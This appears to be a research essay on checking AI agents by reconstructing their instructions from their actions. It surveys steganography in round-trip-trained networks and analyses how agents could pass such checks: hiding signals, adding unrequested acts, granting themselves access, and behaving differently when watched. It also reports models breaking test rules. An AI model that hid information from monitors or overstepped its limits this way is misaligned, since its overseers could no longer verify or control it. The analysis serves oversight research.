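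Letting an agent retry until it passes, as DeAction does up to three times, selects for actions that pass, but much less strongly than training does. Even choosing among finished candidates can go wrong, as with the programs that scored well by repeating their instructions in a comment.

### CycleGAN

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) used round trips to train image translators without matched examples. Suppose a developer has aerial photos and maps but doesn't know which map belongs to which photo. The paper's system, CycleGAN, trains two networks together. F turns a photo x into a map, and G turns a map y into a photo. Two more networks, called *discriminators*, classify images as real or generated, and F and G score better when the discriminators mistake their images for real ones.

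The discriminators only push F to produce something that looks like a map. It could be a map of the wrong place. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a *cycle consistency loss*, which training tries to make small:

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

The first term is the pixel-by-pixel difference between a photo and the version that comes back after a round trip. The second is the same difference for a map.

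The networks learned poorly from the round trip without the discriminators. In one test, they had to label each part of a street photo as road, building, tree and so on. Networks trained on the cycle loss alone labelled 10% of pixels correctly. Those trained with the discriminators alone reached 53%, those trained with both reached 58%, and a system trained on matched pairs reached 85%.

CycleGAN also sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings. The cycle loss can't prevent this, because the round trip still works if G swaps them back. An agent and a reconstructor trained together could do the same with "archive" and "delete". The agent would delete files when told to archive them, the reconstructor would describe deletions as archiving, and every run would pass the test.

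### Roof details that the map didn't show

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photos and 1,000 maps, then tried it on new photos. One photo showed a white roof with black dots. The roof was plain grey on the generated map, yet the network that turns maps back into photos restored the dots in exactly the same places. Nearly every photo they tried had details that disappeared from the map and came back in the reconstructed photo. When they increased the contrast of the generated maps, areas that had looked blank showed a fine pattern.

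They then damaged the maps to see what information G used. Random noise too faint to see, about 3 brightness levels out of 256, changed the recovered photo almost as much as far stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also ruined the recovery. Noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels had little effect. Most of the information about the photo was therefore in tiny differences between pixels, not in the map a person would see.

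The hidden pattern behaved like a code. The researchers edited a tree onto a field in one copy of a photo and onto a different spot in another copy. They recorded how each edit changed the generated map, then added both changes to the original map. From the combined map, G produced a photo with both trees.

Their explanation is that many photos fit the same map, since maps leave out details like roof colour and tree positions. Suppose eight equally common roof patterns all become the same grey square. If G uses only what is visible, it has to guess and will be right one time in eight. But if F makes each of three pixels slightly lighter or darker, there are eight combinations, enough for G to identify the roof every time. The loss rewards perfect recovery, so it rewards F for hiding the missing information in the map.

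Training also changed G. Chu and colleagues found that they could make G produce almost any photo they chose by imperceptibly altering almost any map. The alteration needed became smaller as training went on, so G had become more sensitive to faint signals. They describe this as G cooperating with F.

Requests to agents have the same many-to-one problem. When the WiFi is already on, "turn WiFi on" and "show WiFi settings" can lead to the same actions. Training on agreement would reward the agent for adding something that shows which request it received. That could be a useful note that the WiFi was already on, a pointless switch off and on again, or a signal that no person would notice, such as the order in which the agent opens two menus.

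### Attempts to remove the hidden signal

*High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (Gao, Wei and colleagues, 2021) reports the same thing with faces. An existing editing model added glasses to a portrait and lost the person's wrinkles and moles. When the model then removed the glasses, the wrinkles and moles came back. When asked for a different edit on the second pass, the model tended to ignore it and return something close to the original face, because the hidden signal overrode the instruction.

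Gao and colleagues altered the image between the two steps during training by flipping it, changing its colours, rotating and rescaling it, or adding noise. The model still hid information after every alteration except noise, which helped somewhat but left the images poor and lacking detail. These alterations may have failed because they were part of training, so the model could learn a signal that survived them. An overseer who trains an agent on paraphrased trajectories could run into the same problem.

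Requiring the model to return a face unchanged when nobody had asked for an edit didn't work either, because the model then stopped making requested edits.

Their own solution removed the need to hide anything. It passed the fine details of the original directly to the last stages of the network and added a discriminator that evaluated only fine detail. It scored 4.04 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 5.15 to 6.06 for the four kinds of alteration.

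The equivalent for an agent would be a place to report facts that its actions don't show, such as "WiFi was already on". But this is also the easiest place for the agent to copy out the request, so the overseer would have to check the report against what the agent's tools returned.

### Rewarding a robot for being easy to identify

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, came closer to training an agent on reconstruction. In their method, DIAYN, a simulated robot receives a randomly chosen "skill" z at the start of each run, which is just a label such as 7. A discriminator q looks at the robot's state s (its position, joint angles and so on) and guesses the skill. The robot's reward is

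log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the chance of picking that skill. With 16 equally likely skills, the reward is 0 if the discriminator gives the right skill its starting probability of 1/16, and log 16, or about 2.8, if it is certain. The skill plays the part of the request and the discriminator plays the reconstructor. Both improve together, so Eysenbach and colleagues call this a cooperative game.

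With no other goal, the robots learned to run, hop and do flips, and some of the skills solved standard test tasks. But the researchers warned that a slight difference in states is enough to tell two skills apart. To make the skills differ more, they also rewarded the robots for acting as randomly as possible while keeping each skill identifiable.

In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot on skills specified by continuous numbers instead of labels. Under DIAYN, the robot learned to stand in place and hold different poses, because the discriminator could identify the skill from its joint angles. Two kinds of robot trained this way ended their runs closer to their starting state than robots acting at random. Holding still is predictable, which makes a skill easier to identify. On a task that required jumping over hurdles,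 DIAYN's skills became less useful the longer the robot trained.

Park and colleagues changed the reward so that small differences earned little. Their method learns a summary φ of the robot's state and pays

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

for each move from state s to s′, under the rule that the summaries of two states can't be further apart than the states themselves. A large reward then requires a large change in the world, and the robots learned to travel. For an office agent this would be a dubious fix, since deleting a folder is a large change too.

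Unlike skill 7, an agent's request has a meaning before training starts, so a *fixed* reconstructor wouldn't accept just any distinctive behaviour. But rewarding identifiable behaviour doesn't discourage side effects. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) makes this criticism of a later method, which tries to keep each skill from affecting unrelated things by penalising the information they carry about the skill. If an agent deletes the same file in every run, whatever its request, the deletion carries no information about the request, so such a penalty wouldn't apply to it.

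### When the language in the middle drifts

Hidden signals don't have to be faint. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, chained two translators, one from French to English and one from English to German. They rewarded the first according to how probable the second found the correct German sentence, and they trained the second to translate whatever English it received. The chain doesn't return to French, but its English has the same role as CycleGAN's map. The table gives BLEU scores:

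| Training | French to English | French to German, through English |
|---|---|---|
| None on this task | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second translator only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both, rewarded for the German | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Same, plus a reward for plausible English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Same, plus a reward for matching a picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Training both translators improved the German by eight points but made the English much worse. Training only the second translator had already gained six of those points, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the English getting worse. The extra rewards preserved the English and improved the German further.

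Fluent English can still have the wrong meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of two systems that need to communicate "2 elephants and 1 lion". Without constraints, the systems might settle on "floopy globber". If they only have to use good English, they might settle on "democracy is a political system". The researchers therefore added pictures, which tie the words to something outside the conversation. An agent's trajectory could similarly look like ordinary office work and still contain a private code.

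*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes *natural language autoencoders*, which raise the same concern. One model describes another model's internal state in words, and a partner model rebuilds the state from those words. Researchers have tried using them to audit models. Because the describing model and its partner are trained together, an accurate rebuild doesn't show that the words mean the same thing to a human auditor as to the partner.

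### When a round-trip reward has helped

The closest precedent for training an agent this way is encouraging. In *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to follow directions such as "go down the stairs and wait by the laundry room" through photographed buildings. A second model, the critic, calculated how probable the real instruction was, given the agent's path. The agent's reward combined this probability with a reward for getting close to the destination. The critic learned from human demonstrations and then stayed fixed.

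In unfamiliar buildings, the agent reached its destination 42.5% of the time with the reconstruction reward and 40.6% without it. In familiar buildings, the reward made almost no difference.

The researchers then let the agent practise in the test buildings without telling it where the destinations were. It tried several paths for each instruction and learned to imitate whichever one the critic scored highest. Its success rate rose from 43.1% to 60.5%, and its average path shortened from 15.2 to 9.5 metres. Some of that improvement probably came from getting to know the buildings, but the only feedback the agent received was how well its paths matched the instructions.

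The critic was much less reliable at judging single runs. In one example, the agent took a good route but failed to recognise the laundry room and stopped 5.5 metres from its destination. That run scored 0.54, slightly higher than the 0.53 for a run that ended in exactly the right place. Wang and colleagues chose these two runs for illustration, so they don't show how common such misjudgements are.

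Keeping the reconstructor fixed doesn't fully prevent a system from gaming the test. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) had an image generator draw a picture from a prompt and a fixed model describe the picture. They rewarded the generator for how fully the description covered the prompt, a measure close to one-way coverage. Training made the pictures match unusual prompts better. But when the prompt asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something resembling the number in the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals, and the fixed model included that number in its description. An agent could similarly pass the test by naming a script "archive_old_invoices", whether or not the script archives them.

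Several projects from 2026 use similar rewards. In Krestenitis, Tzelepis and colleagues' *CycleCap* (2026), a model writes eight captions for a photo, and a fixed image generator draws a picture from each. A caption earns a positive reward if its picture resembles the photo more than the group's average. A penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. All four models trained this way improved on three captioning tests and on a test for invented details. The gains were modest, with the largest model rising from 70.5 to 73.0 out of 100 on the broadest captioning test.

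The result depended on the measure used to compare the pictures. With a measure that combines appearance and meaning, one of the smaller models rose from 69.7 to 72.1 on a test of whether its captions could be used to answer questions about the image. With one based mainly on visual structure, its score fell to 64.1 and it made up more details. Training a model on rewards from a measure that misses what matters can therefore make the model worse.

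*EchoGen* (2026) rewards a model for drawing objects in specified positions and then finding them in those positions in the picture. This round-trip reward begins only after earlier training has made both steps reliable, so that the pictures actually show the specified layout.

A video model can pass a round-trip test by ignoring the user's commands to move the camera, since the camera then ends where it started, just as a model can return a ledger intact by never editing it. *WorldCycle* (2026) rewards video models for returning to an earlier view, so it separately measures whether they follow commands. Accuracy on combinations of movements rose from 14% to 55%, although another training method had achieved most of that gain.

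*Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) trains a model to translate mathematics into Lean, and a fixed model translates the Lean back. Its results are harder to interpret because its main measure of success is round-trip agreement itself. A higher score could mean that the Lean is more faithful, or that the original wording is easier to guess from it.

### Training an agent on agreement

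These results suggest some conditions for using agreement as a reward. The agent should already be competent, and the reconstructor should learn from ordinary human behaviour and then stay fixed. The agent also needs a reward or penalty based on something else, such as the real outcome or closeness to its original behaviour. The developer has to measure success by something other than agreement. *CycleCap* and the navigation agent met all of these conditions, at least in their main experiments, whereas CycleGAN's two networks trained together from scratch.

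An agent trained to pass a round-trip test wouldn't need a secret code to get around it. The shopping agent in Fang and colleagues' tests typed nearly the whole request into a search box without being trained to do so. Rewarding agreement between the original and reconstructed instructions would encourage this habit. An overseer can remove the agent's commentary before reconstruction, but can't remove its searches without hiding part of what it did.

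The reward could also discourage honest failure. An agent that stopped because it had no permission to write to the archive would lose its reward, since T′ wouldn't match the request. If it got around the restriction and moved the files, it would earn the reward. Training would favour the unauthorised route unless something else penalised it.

An unusually high agreement rate would be a warning sign. In *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026), a model explains computer-checked proofs in plain language and a second step recovers the facts from that text. One part of the round-trip error stopped falling early in training, which the paper attributes to details the text couldn't carry, such as the exact order of a long sequence. Without hidden signals, a round trip should level off like this. People recovered the instruction from ordinary recordings in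 76% to 80% of cases, so if a trained agent and its reconstructor agreed in 98%, they would have to be using information that ordinary recordings lack. The agent might only be leaving a clearer record, but the overseer should check whether that explains the difference.

Nobody seems to have trained a tool-using language model to act so that a reconstruction of its request matches the original, and then counted its misaligned actions. It is therefore unknown whether the hidden signals found in images would also appear in an agent's trajectory, or how much training that would take. A first experiment could train an agent against one reconstructor, then have people label its actions and run a different reconstructor on the same trajectories. If the first reconstructor's outputs matched the requests much more often than the second's, the agent would probably have learned to pass the test with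 that particular reconstructor.

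## Which kinds of disobedience pass the check, and what reduces them?

An agent can disobey in at least five ways and still leave a record that leads a reconstructor to write "move last year's invoices to the archive". Researchers have seen some of these in agents or models, while others are supported only by argument.

### The agent does the job and something more

Suppose the agent moves the invoices to the archive and then emails copies to someone outside the company. The run passes even if T′ mentions the emails, because one-way coverage ignores additions. In Ning and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's computer-use agent sometimes carried out both the user's task and the attacker's.

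A two-way match would flag the emails, but it would also flag obedient runs, such as the grey bench purchase in Fang and colleagues' example. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs contain an extra act, and T′ is more specific than the request in 10% of the other 990. Switching to a two-way match would then catch at most 10 more disobedient runs and raise 99 more false alarms.

A better rule might have the comparer separate choices the agent had to make to do the task from things it added. Buying a bench requires choosing a colour, so "grey" settles something the request left open. An email sent while archiving invoices is an addition, because the task doesn't require it. Some cases would still be hard, such as an agent that compresses the invoices before moving them, and nobody seems to have tested such a rule.

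No rule for comparing instructions helps if T′ leaves out the emails, as a one-sentence summary easily could.

### The agent breaks a limit on the way

This time the user adds "but don't change who has access to anything". The agent finds that it can't write to the archive, gives itself write access and moves the files. The reconstructor writes "move last year's invoices to the archive".

An agent that had permission all along would lead to the same T′, so a comparer that sees only T′ and T* has to treat both runs alike. It either passes both and misses the broken limit, or flags both because T′ doesn't mention access and raises a false alarm about the obedient agent. Its verdict therefore gives no evidence about whether the agent broke the limit.

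Agents do break stated limits. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cybersecurity exercises with rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol considered in one exercise whether a step would break the rules, then took a different forbidden step. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions to them. When a configuration mistake made an exercise impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems.

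"Solve the exercise" would be a fair one-line summary of all these runs, which suggests they would pass the check, but nobody seems to have tested this by showing them to a reconstructor. AISI found the cheating with a monitor that looked specifically for it, and revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives.

### The reconstructor repairs a flawed run

Suppose there is no archive folder, and the agent moves each invoice to a *file* called "archive". Each invoice overwrites the one before, so only the last one remains. The reconstructor's input shows 300 attempts to move an invoice to "archive", and it writes "move last year's invoices to the archive".

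This is a correct guess at what the user asked for. A reconstructor that gets better at working out the instruction may therefore get worse at exposing this kind of mistake. Its prior also favours the sensible task. If users ask for archiving 20 times as often as deletion, and an agent told to delete is five times as likely to produce the record as one told to archive, archiving is still the better guess, at 4 to 1.

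The evidence for this case is indirect. Back-translators repair faulty sentences, and models that judge agents make similar allowances. Andrade and colleagues describe an agent that was told to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched for the product, put the first result in the cart and stopped, without comparing prices or checking out. The judging model called this a success. In another run, the judge accepted an answer that nothing in the record supported.

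Those judges could see the request, so they knew which task to read into the run. A reconstructor has only the record and its prior, so it may make fewer repairs, especially when the request is unusual. No one seems to have measured this.

### The agent and the checker make the same mistake

The user says "last year" to mean their company's last financial year, and the company's financial years end in June. The agent archives the invoices from the last calendar year instead. If the comparer also assumes the calendar year, the run passes.

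The reconstructor can misread the situation, even though it can't misread a request it hasn't seen. For example, the office might empty the "archive" folder every month. If both the agent and the reconstructor think the folder is permanent storage, T′ will match the request even though the office will delete the invoices.

Fang and colleagues assumed that every request was unambiguous, so their tests provide little evidence about misread requests. But other researchers have measured more generally how often language models make the same mistakes.

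In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

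Some of this agreement doesn't require any shared flaw. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that gave the right answer are counted as sharing an error.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, which is closer to a comparer's work. The researchers rated 450 of the CV-job pairs themselves and measured how far each model's ratings differed from theirs. For two models from different companies, these differences typically had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure is probably too high, because subtracting the same human rating from both models' ratings makes the results more alike.

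They then used one model's answers to mark another's. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. It underrated more accurate models, because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. A comparer that understands requests less well than the agent could raise false alarms for the same reason.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two good models agree often just by being right. Their measure is

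κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two models with those accuracies would reach if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. They would both be right 64% of the time and share a wrong answer about 1% of the time, for an expected agreement of 65%. If they actually agree on 79% of questions, κ is about 0.39. (The researchers' own version also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.)

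Nine models then judged written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with how similar the judge was to the model being judged. This is partly because accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble good judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Better models should misread fewer requests, but the remaining misreadings may be harder for another model to notice.

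More misreadings pass the check if the comparer tends to misread requests the same way the agent does. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the agent misreads 100 requests, each with three possible wrong readings, and the comparer misreads half of those requests. If the comparer chose among the wrong readings at random, about 17 runs would pass. If it chose the agent's reading 60% of the time, 30 would pass.

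The two studies measured similarity mostly on multiple-choice questions, with models from mid-2025 or earlier. Their results make shared misreadings plausible, but no one has yet measured how often an agent and a comparer misread the same instruction in the same way.

### The harm comes later

Suppose the agent archives the invoices exactly as the user asked, but does so because having them in one place will help it do something unauthorised next week. An honest agent would leave the same record. By Bayes' rule, the actions can't change the odds between the two purposes, because they are equally likely under either one. A fuller description would reveal the changed permissions in the earlier example, but it wouldn't help here because no action has been left out.

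This case is supported only by argument, not by empirical evidence. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview examines the risk that the model's actions contribute to serious harm later, but examining a risk doesn't show how often it happens. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only the immediate and direct costs of an action.

An overseer could try to infer a single purpose from many runs, but this would probably cause many false alarms, because a person's unrelated requests over a month could easily look like parts of a plan.

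An agent that is aware of being watched may also try to look obedient. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

### Hiding the request and the agent's explanations

A reconstructor that hasn't seen the request can't deliberately adjust its account of the run to match it. But it raises more false alarms, because it can't check the request for details it missed. The agent's searches and file names can still reveal the request.

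Hiding the agent's explanations too makes sense, because they may not match its private reasoning. AISI compared models' private reasoning with what they told users, in tests where the earlier record already contained reasoning about sabotage. The two didn't match in 65% of the cases where Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, compared with 5% to 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

But the agent's private reasoning revealed the sabotage, so deleting everything the agent writes would also delete valuable evidence. However, Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. An overseer could keep the agent's words from the reconstructor and give them to a separate monitor.

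A check can work reasonably well without the agent's explanations. DeAction, the most accurate of the three checks that Ning and colleagues compared, never reads the agent's reasoning. But hiding the explanations isn't enough by itself. The judges in Andrade and colleagues' study still approved too many runs when they saw only the actions and screens.

### Using a different model

Choosing a checker from another company should reduce shared mistakes, but perhaps not by much. In Kim and colleagues' 71-model dataset, with accuracy held constant, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they gave the same wrong answer about 13 points more often.

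In the larger dataset, coming from the same company added about 7 points, having the same base architecture added about 8, and the same difference in accuracy added 5. An overseer should therefore avoid a checker built on the same base model as the agent, but can't assume that leading models from different companies are independent.

A weaker model's mistakes might be more unusual, but it would also make more mistakes. Andrade and colleagues found that judges were more prone to approve bad runs when the judge was weaker and when the agent was stronger. Using a judge from a different model family didn't remove this tendency. In Fang and colleagues' tests, mixing models beat the best single model on only one of three tasks.

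Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the errors of each model-judge pair against known answers. An overseer could do this with old requests whose meaning the users have since confirmed. Someone would have to collect those requests, and the results would go out of date whenever the model or the judge changed.

### Listing the effects before naming a goal

Before guessing the instruction, the reconstructor could list everything the agent changed. For the examples so far, the list might include "emailed 300 files to an outside address", "gave itself write access to the archive" or "300 files moved, one file remains". A comparer that receives this list along with T′ might catch extra acts, broken limits and repaired mistakes.

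This remedy has some indirect support, since DeAction worked best with short descriptions of each step. A model writes each description while the agent keeps working, so the check doesn't have to wait for the descriptions. At 41 tokens each, the descriptions for a 200-step run would total about 8,200 tokens, while the screenshots would take more than 200,000.

Even so, 8,200 tokens is far longer than a one-sentence instruction, so the list loses much of the benefit of compression. It would also contain many harmless effects, such as temporary files and new log entries, which a strict comparer might flag. And it can include only effects that appear in the record. If the file system gave no warning that each invoice was overwriting the last, the reconstructor would have to work that out from the commands.

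### Comparing fact by fact

A comparer that looks at two whole sentences can overlook a small addition. Splitting T′ and T* into separate facts, as BiFact does, makes it look for a match for each one. In the emailed invoices example, "to an outside address" would match nothing in the request.

More comparisons mean more chances of a mistake. If T′ contains six facts, and each has an independent 5% chance of failing to match when it should, about 26% of obedient runs will contain at least one false mismatch. Task Shield, which also compares the request with the agent's actions piece by piece, raised many false alarms on Ning and colleagues' benchmark.

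Even without splitting the instructions, the comparer might do better if it could give finer-grained answers, such as "covers the request but adds something". Andrade and colleagues' judges caught 36% of failed website runs when they had to choose between success and failure, and 47% when they could also answer "partial success", which the researchers counted as failure. On desktop tasks, the share rose only from 61% to 63%.

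### Sampling several reconstructions

A model can produce different answers to the same question, so an overseer could ask for five reconstructions and follow the majority. This improves accuracy only if each reconstruction is more likely to be right than wrong. If each has an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. If each has a 48% chance, the majority is right only 46% of the time.

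That lower figure is realistic for direct judges. In a test with thousands of samples, Andrade and colleagues found that a single verdict on a failed website run was right 48% of the time. Taking a majority vote raised the share of failures caught on websites from 47% to 48% and lowered it on desktops from 63% to 62%. Fang and colleagues found that asking a direct judge the same question five times lowered its average Macro-F1 from 0.485 to 0.448, although it helped in some combinations of task and model.

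Nobody seems to have tested voting among reconstructions. Reconstructions might vary more usefully than verdicts, because a reconstructor can mention the emails in one and leave them out of another. The overseer could flag the run if any of five reconstructions mentions something the user didn't ask for. If each has an independent 30% chance of mentioning the emails, at least one of the five will mention them 83% of the time. But if each also has a 10% chance of inventing an extra act, the check will flag 41% of obedient runs.

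Sampling five reconstructions instead of one takes five times as much compute and does little to correct a shared misunderstanding. If the model misinterprets the "archive" folder as permanent storage, all five reconstructions will probably contain the same error.

### Asking which of several alternatives fits best

Instead of asking an open question, the overseer could give a model several similar instructions and ask which best explains the actions:

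- move last year's invoices to the archive
- copy last year's invoices to the archive
- delete last year's invoices
- move last year's invoices to the archive and email copies to someone

The real request is on the list but isn't marked as such for the model. A vague request can get the highest rating without matching a detailed T′ word for word, which should reduce false alarms. The model should rate how likely the actions are under each instruction and ignore how common the instruction is, so that ordinary requests aren't rated higher just for being common.

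The drawback is that someone has to think of the right alternatives in advance. If the agent changed access permissions and no option mentions permissions, "move last year's invoices to the archive" will look like the best answer. A "none of these" option would help, although a model might rarely choose it. With four options, a model that guesses at random will also pick the real request a quarter of the time.

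"Move" is the best explanation of the agent's commands even in the case where the invoices overwrote one another. To catch this error, the list would have to describe outcomes, such as "all the invoices are in the archive" and "only one invoice is left". To catch the misread request, it would also need to distinguish the calendar year from the financial year, but a model that missed this ambiguity when reading the request would probably miss it again when writing the list.

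### Asking the user before an irreversible step

Only the user knows for certain that "last year" meant the financial year. A confirmation prompt that reads "this will archive the invoices dated January to December" lets the user notice the mistake. The user would miss it if the prompt read "Archive last year's invoices", because they would take "last year" to mean the financial year. The prompt should therefore describe the action's effects as well as its apparent purpose.

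InferAct alerts the user only to runs it flags, which doesn't help with errors the check misses. To catch those, the user also has to review some unflagged runs. In Fang and colleagues' simulation, checking every run helped the shopping agent more than following InferAct's flags did, but the simulated user had the correct answers and never got tired.

Fang and colleagues argue that SeeAct, a web agent, places too much of a burden on users by requiring a person to approve every action. In Anthropic's test, people approved most of the plainly dangerous commands. Wrong dates in a harmless-looking prompt would be even harder to notice.

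The overseer therefore has to choose a short list of steps that need approval. For the invoices, the list might include sending email outside the company and overwriting files, but not moving files between folders, which is easy to reverse. The user would see few prompts, but the wrong year's invoices would stay in the archive until someone looked for them.
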